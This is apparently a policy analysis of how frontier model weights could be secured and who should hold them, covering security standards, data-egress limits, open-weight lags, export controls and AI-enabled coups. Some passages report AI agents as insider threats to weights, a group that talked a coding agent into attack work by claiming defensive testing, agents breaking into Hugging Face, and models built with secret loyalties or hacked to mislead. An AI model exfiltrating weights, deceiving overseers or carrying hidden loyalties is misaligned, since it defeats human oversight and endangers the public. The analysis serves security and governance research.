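*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard meant to withstand an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft. Under the standard, the developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the machines that train or run the model would sit in "weight enclaves", where only approved code could run.

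Each enclave would have to fit inside one building, and no network could connect it directly to another enclave. Large data transfers would use encrypted physical media. These restrictions might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question.

They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Much of the work has to come before that decision because buildings, chips and vetting programs take years to prepare. A government that took custody in an emergency would face the same delay.

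Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own research and whose best model is worth more used internally than sold to customers. Such a company might accept complete isolation. A company that needs customers to pay for its next training run could isolate only the models it has not released.

Better chips could narrow this gap, because a model's weights must be unencrypted somewhere while the model runs. Today's AI chips do not fully meet the draft standard, partly because manufacturers do not design them to resist physical attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends work on stronger hardware protection, including for national security sites where existing secure enclaves are not good enough.

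Some companies are already building software to prevent weight theft. OPAQUE, for example, has published an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that ties weights to approved hardware. But *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, so it shows little about how well the protection would survive a serious attack.

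### Insiders and suppliers

RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a major risk but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to a few dozen at most, which others thought unnecessary or impractical. A developer can avoid some of this conflict by letting most researchers work with the weights through an interface that prevents copying.

Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting and monitoring, with two people required for the most sensitive operations. They call this the best a private company can do to imitate government clearances but are unsure whether it is enough. A company can interview an applicant's friends and former employers but cannot search intelligence files for the applicant's contacts with a foreign spy agency.

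An AI agent with access to the weights is also an insider and could try to copy them out, so the weaknesses METR found in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents matter for preventing theft.

Protecting a company's research methods would require even more intrusive measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that a top-level program might restrict researchers' travel and communications, since much of the knowledge of those methods is in their heads.

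Attackers could also reach a custodian through its suppliers, since a compromised chip, software package or batch of training data could weaken its defences from within. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to inspect critical parts and to use encryption devices from two different makers on links between sites, so that one maker's mistake does not expose the traffic. They admit that nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has manipulated.

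A government can help protect the weights with NSA-certified encryption devices, which meet a higher standard than ordinary commercial ones, and a program for buying chips from trusted factories. Contractors can also use these, so a developer could benefit without giving up its weights. But a state project would probably buy its AI chips from the same few companies as everyone else, and would inherit any flaws in those chips.

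### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights have one advantage over most secrets, which is that the file is very large. Suppose a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, it would take

8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

to leave. If hardware limited all outgoing data to 100 gigabytes a day, it would take ten days. The custodian should set the limit for the smallest useful copy, because a version stored at half a byte per weight would take only five.

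The right limit on outgoing data depends on how much legitimate users need. A token of text takes up roughly four bytes. If 10,000 employees each received 100,000 tokens a day, they would need 4 gigabytes a day, and at that limit stealing the full 1-terabyte file would take 250 days. If 100 million customers each received 2,000 tokens a day, they would need 800 gigabytes a day, and a thief could copy out the file in 30 hours. A developer could serve those customers from 20 sites, each with a much lower limit, but it would then have to guard all 20.

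This may explain some of the disagreement RAND found among experts, some of whom considered these limits extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both groups could be right about different services. For an unreleased model that only employees use, strict limits look well worth the inconvenience.

Where the volume of traffic is high, checking its content can help. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's outputs so that a thief cannot easily hide the weights in them. It aims to make a hidden transfer take days or years instead of minutes or hours, and to move developers from SL3 to SL4. But the delay is useful only if someone notices the theft before the transfer finishes, and no network limit can stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

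### What governments have and what they have lost

Governments can offer classified buildings, legal powers to investigate staff, and counterintelligence agencies that know what foreign spies are trying to steal. Rosen wants the US government to share more of its classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies. But American agencies have had these advantages for decades, and their record is mixed.

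Vetting employees can make a project safer, but it also creates records that a rival could use to decide which employees to approach. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-investigation records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Officials linked the hackers to China. The records included what applicants for security clearances had revealed about their finances, families and foreign contacts.

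In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The following year, criminals and states used some of them in attacks around the world. One of these attacks, WannaCry, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. A stolen model could spread the same way, and the first thief's purposes would have little effect on how later users used it.

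A third case is closer to the theft of weights. In 2016 a CIA employee copied the agency's own hacking tools, and the CIA learned of it about a year later, when WikiLeaks began to publish them. An internal inquiry put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, so the thief may have taken far more data than the trillion-weight model in the example contains. The inquiry concluded that the CIA might never have noticed if the thief had quietly given the material to another country. The employee had a clearance and worked in a secure building, but the agency had neglected ordinary monitoring and controls on copying.

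Even the Manhattan Project, which supporters of state custody often cite, failed to keep its main secret. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design.

These cases show that a state needs more than clearances and guarded buildings to keep the weights from being stolen, but they do not prove that governments are worse custodians than companies. Intelligence agencies attract more determined attackers than most businesses, and the personnel office was not a guarded weapons laboratory. RAND also lists Google and Microsoft alongside the intelligence agencies as organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security.

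The state could also supply vetting, intelligence and specialised equipment while the weights stayed with the developer. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks developers should have to do much more. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic's own June framework includes security requirements for weights. But no security law could protect a company from its own government, and RAND says resisting that government would be much harder than resisting foreign spies.

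Other custodians would start from a weaker position. An independent escrow agent would need the same buildings and vetting as a developer, with much less money to pay for them. An international body would employ people from countries that spy on one another and depend on its members for counterintelligence. The IAEA, for example, admitted in 2012 that hackers had taken data from one of its old servers. The regulator in *Certified Safe* would also have to protect its information and vet its staff, even if it never held a complete copy of the weights.

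### One holder or several

The simplest case for a single custodian is that every extra copy gives thieves another chance. Suppose each holder has an independent 10 percent risk of theft over some period (an invented figure). With three holders, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − 0.1)³ = 1 − 0.729 ≈ 27 percent.

A single holder would be the only place to steal the model, so every interested state would target it. If the extra effort raised the holder's risk of theft from 10 percent to 27 percent, it would lose its safety advantage.

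The calculation for three holders may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that thieves can attack all three as hard as they would attack one. If they had to divide a fixed budget, each holder's risk might fall to, say, 4 percent, and the chance of a theft from at least one would be about 11.5 percent. But money might not be much of a constraint for a rich state with one overriding target.

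The risk also depends on whether the holders share weaknesses. If each holder's 10 percent risk came entirely from a flaw in a chip that all three used, a thief could rob either all of them or none, and the chance of at least one theft would stay at 10 percent. So for a given risk at each holder, independence makes full copies riskier, even though it makes a split key safer.

The weakest holder usually matters more than the number of holders. If three holders had independent theft risks of 2, 10 and 30 percent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 38 percent. Removing the riskiest holder would cut it to about 12 percent. A government comparing custodians should therefore look first for badly protected copies.

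A comparison of custodians should count the sites that hold the weights as well as the owners. A single company that serves customers from 20 data centers may have more exposed copies than three governments with one vault each. Transferring the weights to a safer custodian also adds a holder unless the developer deletes its own copies.

### Evidence that would settle the comparison

The most direct test would be to give companies and government sites files of random numbers the same size as a frontier model's weights, then let the same expert teams try to steal them. The sites would need to do similar work, because weights sitting in storage are much easier to protect than those of a model serving millions of people. The teams should include people with legitimate access, and the testers should record whether each theft succeeded and how long it took to detect.

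A fair test would be expensive. Researchers would need about 80 attempts against each type of custodian to tell a 10 percent success rate from a 27 percent one, using the usual statistical standards of a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Few teams could imitate a top-priority state operation even once. Researchers could still use smaller tests to measure detection times and find weak sites.

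Governments have some of the missing evidence in classified records. Reviewers with clearances could compare serious attempts and successful thefts at weapons laboratories, intelligence agencies, defense contractors and AI companies. They would have to allow for how hard attackers tried and for undiscovered thefts, because a simple count of known breaches would be misleading.

The extra attention that a single holder attracts is harder to measure, because no country has yet put all its frontier weights in one place. Counterintelligence agencies could compare foreign spying on a contractor before and after it won a uniquely important military program. A single well-protected site would look much better than several if attempts rose only slightly. If they rose several times over, the case for a single site would depend on whether its defences had improved by at least as much.

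## How long exclusive custody can prevent misuse

Exclusive custody delays misuse for a limited time, probably between a few months and a year at the current pace of AI development. Even if the custodian never loses the weights, an attacker can misuse the model through its public service or wait for another developer to make one that is just as good.

### Three routes to misuse

| Route | What can block it | Does a new custodian help? |
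|---|---|---|
| An outsider uses the hosted service | Filters, account checks and monitoring, or closing the service to the public | Only if it runs these better or serves fewer people |
| Someone obtains the weights | Protection against theft, fewer copies, no open release | Yes, if it guards the file better |
| Someone uses another model of equal ability | Rules for every developer, limits on training and chips, better defences | No |

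Attackers have already misused a hosted service on a large scale. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign against about thirty organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the group persuaded Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive testing, then left 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work to it. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the model was running on its service, and it would have seen nothing if the group had run its own copy. A state agency or an international body that sold access to the public would need the same filters and monitoring. Splitting the key to the stored weights would not prevent this kind of misuse once the key holders had agreed to start the service.

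Other developers can catch up quickly. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* reports that by early May, Britain's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable in its tests. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June, the day after the US export order took Anthropic's best models offline. GLM-5.2 was weaker than those models, but an order to Anthropic could not have stopped its release.

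A government that took over every American frontier developer would remove the domestic part of this problem, but it would still have to deal with Chinese models, including the open ones.

### How far open models lag behind

The time lag between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates how long a dangerous ability stays behind safeguards. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index of ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, make similar comparisons for hacking.

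| Measurement | Ability | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | The best at the time | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |

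The newest hacking test fits this range. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, about five months before Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held, while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

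These gaps are counted from a closed model's release. Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so exclusive control can last longer than the gaps indicate. A model may also do well on an index but lack the skill an attacker needs. Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind overall but about five months behind on AISI's networks, which suggests that custodians should measure the gap separately for each danger.

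### What the same ability costs later

Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that continues, a task that costs *c* today will cost

*c* / 13ᵗ

after *t* years. A 100-fold fall would take about 21 months.

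The rate of decline varies widely between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year for two mathematics benchmarks, and 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year for the price of tokens at a given level of performance. At 3.23-fold a year, a 100-fold fall would take almost four years.

Price is already a weak barrier to hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British test from March 2026 in which the best public model completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 per attempt. If prices fall at Epoch AI's rate, the same attempt would cost £5 a year later, and someone with £65,000 could make 13,000 attempts instead of 1,000. If the cost of a more demanding task fell from $1 million to $10,000, many more people could afford it.

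The hardware needed to run a model with a given ability also shrinks over time. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Once a model with a given ability can run on such a card, a government can no longer find its users by looking for large clusters of chips.

### How much time custody buys

The open-weight gap gives a simple estimate of how long exclusive custody lasts. Let *h* be the number of months that a custodian has a model before anyone, including itself, releases a closed model of equal ability, and let *g* be the open-weight gap. The ability then stays out of the public's hands for

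*T* = *h* + *g*

months. If *h* is 2 (an assumed figure) and *g* is between 3 and 7, as in the 2026 measurements, *T* is between 5 and 9 months. During the last *g* of these, outsiders may be able to use a closed model with the same ability, though only through a service with safeguards.

This estimate assumes that nobody steals the weights, that open-weight developers keep publishing and that the gap stays the same. If someone stole the weights, custody would no longer prevent the thief from misusing them. American officials suspect Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press. If this is an important reason they keep up, a custodian that never offered its model to the public might get more than nine months. The Chinese government could also lengthen the gap by stopping its companies from publishing their best weights.

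The estimate also affects when a government should start improving security. Thiergart and colleagues hope that developers can reach the highest security level within six months of deciding to. A custodian that decided only after training a dangerous model might finish the work at about the time an open model caught up, so the new defences would mostly protect later models.

### Why restraining use is harder than restraining training

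A government that wanted more than a few months of protection from misuse would have to slow everyone's AI development. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to do this before they decide to. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause enormous harm directly, help build a model that could, or be modified into either. Governments should prevent the training of such models, because controlling their use would be much harder.

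Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. Running the finished model takes far fewer; Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. An inspector could watch 100,000 chips at one training site, but the same chips could form more than 1,500 separate groups of 64, each able to run the model. Inspectors would have to find each group and check either that it ran only approved models or that nobody was using it for something like weapons design.

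The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, on which Barnett builds, would leave groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little to hold Kimi K3 at four-bit precision but plenty for GLM-5.2. Barnett therefore has good reason to expect that an unmonitored group of chips could run a dangerous model.

Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose control and considers five almost impossible to reverse. These are continued improvement in training methods, the invention of completely new ones, the development of a dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can operate and copy itself without human help. The spread of chips to places where nobody tracks them would be difficult to reverse but not hopeless. Political obstacles, such as the influence of AI companies or a refusal to admit foreign inspectors,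 could change more easily. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

Nobody can say exactly when it would be too late, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments could require new AI chips to report their location, steer small buyers towards renting chips in large data centers, and keep chipmaking equipment in countries likely to accept inspections. They could also make developers report dangerous abilities and incidents. These measures would make it possible to halt AI development later without stopping it now.

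The weakness of this argument is that a government could use it to justify almost any restriction at any time if the point of no return is invisible. The argument works best for measures that are cheap and easy to cancel, such as keeping records of chip sales. It is harder to make for chips that must report their location to work, since foreign customers might reject them as they rejected the Clipper chip. Barnett's definition is also very broad. Many capable models could be modified to help with AI research, so officials would still have to decide how much help is too much.

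Custody can begin only once the weights exist, and by then the government has already missed its easiest chance to prevent misuse.

### Where export controls can still act

Export controls mostly cannot reach published weights because, as Tech Policy Press notes, nobody can contain their spread. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the American rule of January 2025 exempted the weights of any model that counted as "published".

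Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at other points in the chain. The clearest is before publication, when the developer still has the only copies. An American rule could require a licence to publish a dangerous model, subject to the free speech objections, but it would not bind a Chinese developer.

Governments can also restrict access to chips and the machines that make them. Just Security concludes that controls on chipmaking equipment still cause meaningful costs and delays, though they can no longer determine which country leads in AI. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) predicted that the Trump administration would put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. A listing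 could slow a company's next model but would not remove the copies of earlier models that people have already downloaded.

Governments can also regulate the companies that host open models, as MacCarthy pointed out. Woodward and Rogoyski quote a July letter in which the Little Tech Association, a group of start-ups, argued that most people will use the largest open models through specialised hosts. Those hosts can check customers' identities, keep logs and limit how fast anyone uses a model. In a survey cited in the letter, nearly half of the start-ups that replied ran most of their work on open-weight models, mainly on their own hardware or with American hosts. American rules could therefore cover much of that use, though not use by foreign attackers.

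### What restriction costs defenders and allies

Restricting a model also keeps it from people who would use it for defence. In July 2025, an AI agent built by Google found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the maintainers fixed it before anyone could exploit it. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an IBM study that found that organisations using AI and automation extensively in security saved more than $2 million on an average breach.

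Some argue that the June 2026 shutdown exposed a serious weakness in allied countries. Businesses and governments lost access to two models without warning or any contractual remedy, and some companies had to stop in the middle of a task. The order applied to Anthropic itself, so customers who reached the models through a large cloud platform lost access too. Attackers could keep using open models, or abuse closed ones through ordinary accounts. An allied country could therefore lose its best tools for defence while still facing attackers with almost the same abilities.

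Woodward and Rogoyski document interrupted work rather than a successful attack, and the shutdown lasted less than three weeks. They accept that most intrusions still exploit basic failings such as old software and default passwords, and that a country with little money would gain more from fixing these than from training a model. Their argument is more convincing for a long restriction. If an ally lost access to frontier models for a year while open models kept improving, its defenders could fall well behind.

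Allies would also respond to the threat of another shutdown. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Washington's ability to deny the signal in a crisis helped persuade Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Repeated restrictions on AI could lead to more frontier developers abroad, whose models no American custodian would control. Few countries could afford to follow Europe's example, because the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. More would probably store Chinese open weights in case they lost access to American models.

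Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to publish their criteria for restrictions and consult allies in advance. Allied cybersecurity agencies, operators of essential services and teams that respond to attacks would keep their access when others lost it. Every user adds some risk of misuse through the service, but a few hundred vetted organisations are much easier to monitor than the public.

### Whether a short delay is enough

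Supporters of a restricted release reply that defenders need only a head start. A delay of several months may be enough if defenders can repair the most important systems before attackers get an equally capable model.

The Mythos release is the best test so far. Partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within eight weeks of the April announcement. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 30 weeks after that announcement. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, open models had caught up by then. With about 50 organisations taking part, the early findings came to roughly 200 each, so an average partner would have had to fix

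200 / 30 ≈ 7

flaws a week to finish in time. A large software company could probably manage that, but a few volunteers maintaining an open-source program might not. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. Hospitals and power companies then have to install the repairs, and some run old equipment that they cannot easily update.

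The delay was still worthwhile because users of Kimi K3.1 Pro could no longer exploit, on an updated machine, any flaw that the partners had repaired before November. GPT-5.5 shortened Anthropic's exclusive lead to about a month, but it was a closed model, so OpenAI could still monitor its users.

Repairing known flaws may not protect a network from the next generation of models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one could do the same by about the middle of 2027. Defenders would need a new head start with each major advance, and would have to use it to redesign networks as well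 as install updates.

A head start of this length would be far less useful against a model that could help design a pathogen, because biological defences are slow, as Amodei described. If a vaccine took three years and exclusive custody lasted nine months, the public would be exposed for more than two years. To close that gap, governments would have to stop every developer from releasing such a model, or build defences that work against many pathogens before anyone trained it.

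## Which arrangement leaves too much power in too few hands

A custodian that keeps a model away from criminals and rival states can still use the model. If nobody else had a model as capable, the custodian might use its own to take political power, and the better it guarded the weights, the longer it would keep that advantage.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues in detail that one person or a small group could seize power, even in an established democracy, by using AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

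### Rulers who need fewer people

Even a dictator depends on other people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out policies, and enough workers have to turn up to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, and some can warn the plotters' opponents. Suppose a coup needs the help of *n* people, each with an independent chance *q* of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all of them cooperate is

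(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each person independently has a 2 percent chance of refusing to cooperate (an invented figure), a plot that needs 200 people has a 1.8 percent chance of getting everyone's cooperation. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is 90 percent.

The formula is too simple because people watch one another. Coup leaders try to make success look inevitable, because waverers then tend to give in together. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. But soldiers who expect each other to defend the constitution can hold firm together, which helps explain why mature democracies rarely have coups. If machines did the soldiers' work, a democracy's history of few coups would be a poor guide to its future risk.

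A leader might openly commission AI systems that obey one person. Forethought describes a hypothetical army that rushes to buy robots as tensions rise with a rival. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the developer trains them to follow both the law and the commander-in-chief without specifying which takes priority. Some of the robots might then carry out an illegal order, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

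The loyalty could also be secret. A company's chief executive might replace most of the research staff with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive. That model would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on, and the company could eventually sell a later version to the armed forces. Researchers can already train models to deceive users about their aims, but the deception is basic and easy to discover. Hiding a loyalty in a leading model today would take a lot of technical work, and somebody would probably notice. Automated research would remove many of the people who might notice, which makes the gaps METR found in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents more worrying.

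A few people could have exclusive access to the strongest models. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and once AI speeds up its own development, those internal models could be far more capable than the public ones. A chief executive might demand a version with no safeguards or logs, and a head of state might demand one on national security grounds. Either could use it to hack into the army's autonomous weapons, design new ones or plan a political campaign.

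Power depends on chips as much as on weights. Forethought calculates that by 2030 a leading project might be able to run one to ten billion copies of an AI system as efficient as the human brain. Someone with the weights but few chips could not run nearly that many.

All of these scenarios require AI well beyond what existed when Forethought wrote in 2025. Openly or secretly loyal systems are dangerous mainly if governments or armies come to depend on them. Exclusive access could be dangerous sooner, because a leader could use it to build weapons in secret or to get better at ordinary politics. The weapons would still require factories and materials that outsiders might notice, so the political use seems more likely to come first.

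### What each controller could do

A company head would have the best opportunity to build a secret loyalty into a model, but would have no lawful command over soldiers or police. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) sketches a coup by a frontier developer whose model can create new weapons of mass destruction or is extraordinarily persuasive. The model works as intended, but the company's leaders decide to seek power, and the government cannot stop them. The scenario is a paragraph long and doesn't explain how the company would use a persuasive model to take control of a country. Forethought describes one possible route, in which a company with a huge robot workforce responds to an antitrust case by building an army of small drones.

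The company would have to keep such a plan secret until the state was too weak to respond. In June 2026 the US government got Anthropic's two best models switched off within hours, so a developer that revealed its intentions early would probably lose.

The government's response could instead concentrate too much power in the state. Wasil and colleagues consider a separate scenario in which automated research escapes human control. They recommend that officials halt the work and secure the weights within 48 hours, and they expect the United States would then probably nationalize AI development. If that left the state with the only frontier system, the president would have less need for secrecy than any company's chief executive, because the law already gives the president command of the armed forces and much of the government.

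Forethought describes how a head of state could exploit this position without robot soldiers. AI advisers help the ruling party win elections and find legal grounds to prosecute its opponents. Cheap AI labor also lets officials selectively enforce laws they previously lacked the staff to enforce. The government then blames a secret cyberattack on a foreign power and uses it to justify emergency rule. AI that obeys the head of state has replaced many of the civil servants who might have refused to take part or told a journalist. If the state also earned most of its revenue from AI instead of taxpayers, it would have less reason to keep the public prosperous, as in some countries that depend on oil revenue.

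Military officers are a separate risk under state custody. Forethought describes a scenario in which a few officers hack an AI adviser that most of the armed forces rely on, so that it tells everyone at once that a coup has already succeeded. Moving the weights from the president's office to the Pentagon would therefore change who could attempt a coup without making one much harder.

The trustees of a company such as Anthropic are poorly placed to seize power because they have no weights, chips or staff of their own. The greater danger is that they would fail to notice the chief executive seizing it, especially if an AI system secretly loyal to the chief executive gave them misleading reports.

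An international body could make a coup harder because its members distrust one another. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a nine-country plan in which six members would have to agree to unlock the weights. But whoever ran the data centers could still misuse a model once it was unlocked, and the leaders of a coup in the host country could seize the data centers. If the body had a worldwide monopoly, no outside project would be strong enough to resist it. Shared custody lowers the chance that one leader takes control, but the consequences would be worse if one did.

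Giving control to the public can mean publishing the weights or giving citizens shares in the developer. Publishing the weights prevents anyone from having exclusive access to that model, but the developer can still keep a better one to itself, and the owners of the largest data centers can still run far more copies than anyone else. A large public shareholding with voting rights could even add to the head of state's power, since elected politicians would probably choose who cast the votes.

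### One Western project or several

State custody usually implies a single national project, which some supporters would open to allied countries. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with letting several compete. It is a rough research note with a tentative conclusion, but it breaks the question down well.

Merging Western AI developers into one project would reduce racing by removing most of the competition between them, although teams inside the project might still compete. The gain could be modest, because regulation might restrain separate companies too, and competition also gives them reasons to examine each other's products and publish safety research.

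Pooling Western chips in a merged project might lengthen the American lead over China and give the project more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and could try to slow the United States by blockading Taiwan. The Western project might also lose time to bureaucracy. Politicians who had created it to beat China would find it hard to order a pause, even with a large lead.

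Security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. It could also grow to have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which would have a stronger motive to steal the weights.

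Concerns about power weigh strongly against merging competing AI companies into a single project. A merger would remove the rival experts most able to expose wrongdoing. The project could keep its best models to itself because no competitor could take its customers. It would also work closely with the government. Its founders could require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but a powerful project might later ignore that rule. Competing companies have a stronger reason to keep sharing access because they have to sell good products to survive.

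Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good because of this concentration of power, and that anyone very confident it would be good should be less confident.

It also rejects the idea that a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if the total revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the market equally and both make a profit. A government could limit the leader's advantage by making it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. If the leader's effective compute grew twentyfold a year, its rivals could get models about nine months behind. The rule would spread power, but it would also create more copies of the weights that could be stolen.

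### The case for ending the race

Supporters of a merger argue that the race itself is dangerous, because every additional project is another chance for somebody to build a system that nobody can control, and each developer has a reason to hurry. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

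*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers some support for merging AI firms. In its formal model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry into more firms moves resources towards speed and raises the risk of disaster. Once there are enough firms, they race even though each expects to lose from AGI. Merging firms can improve welfare in some versions of the model, but so can regulating resources, binding commitments and the entry of a cautious public developer.

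Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster competition might make development. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best scientists in every field. Slowing down gives safety research more time and so usually reduces the danger. A competing lab will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk of catastrophe, by at least

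*h* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much labs prefer earlier payoffs. κ is how much arriving sooner improves a lab's chance of winning, and π is the share of its expected payoff that comes from the winner's prize. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates.

For three labs, Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, which makes *h* about 8.3 percent a month. For a single lab, the second term disappears and *h* falls to 0.25 percent, so one company would accept many delays that three competitors would reject.

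| Full-speed risk assumed | Risk with three racing labs | Risk if all follow the best common pace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 5.8% | 69 points |
| 25% | 25% | 3.8% | 21 points |

In the higher-risk case, racing labs finish in 18 months, while labs under the common rule take 69 months. With two labs, each would use 11 percent of its computing power to make its AI more capable. That share would rise to 50 percent with three labs and 95 percent with four, the most the model allows.

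Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capabilities, so the model does not show that a race is this dangerous. In the higher-risk case, the common rule allows labs to spend only 0.06 percent on capabilities, which is close to a complete halt. The results are useful for comparing policies if the assumptions are roughly right, but they are not forecasts.

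### Which premises decide the question

Whether a merger is worthwhile depends most on how likely a catastrophe is without one, so people who agree about coups can still disagree about merging. If merging achieved everything that Gan's common rule does, it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 69 or 21 percentage points. Forethought puts the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, so on that view a merger could lower the risk by fewer than 10 points. For someone who considers a permanent dictatorship as bad as the catastrophe, a merger is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of dictatorship by less than it lowers the chance of catastrophe.

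A merger of only Western projects would also leave out China, so it would not by itself prevent a race with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that such a race could end in defeat, war or the loss of human control over AI. War becomes more likely if governments automate nuclear decisions or fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. The paper sees little sign so far that China is set on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, an American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could start the race that its supporters wanted to win. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage, and regards international cooperation as a safer way to prevent anyone from gaining one.

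Gan's results also weaken the claim that only a merger would work. A binding rule on the pace of research reduces risk as much as a merger does, while leaving three companies able to check each other. But if only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals still spend 35 percent of their computing power on capabilities, and the risk falls only from 75 to 57 percent. A rule would also need strong enforcement, because a company that cheated in secret could still win the prize. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

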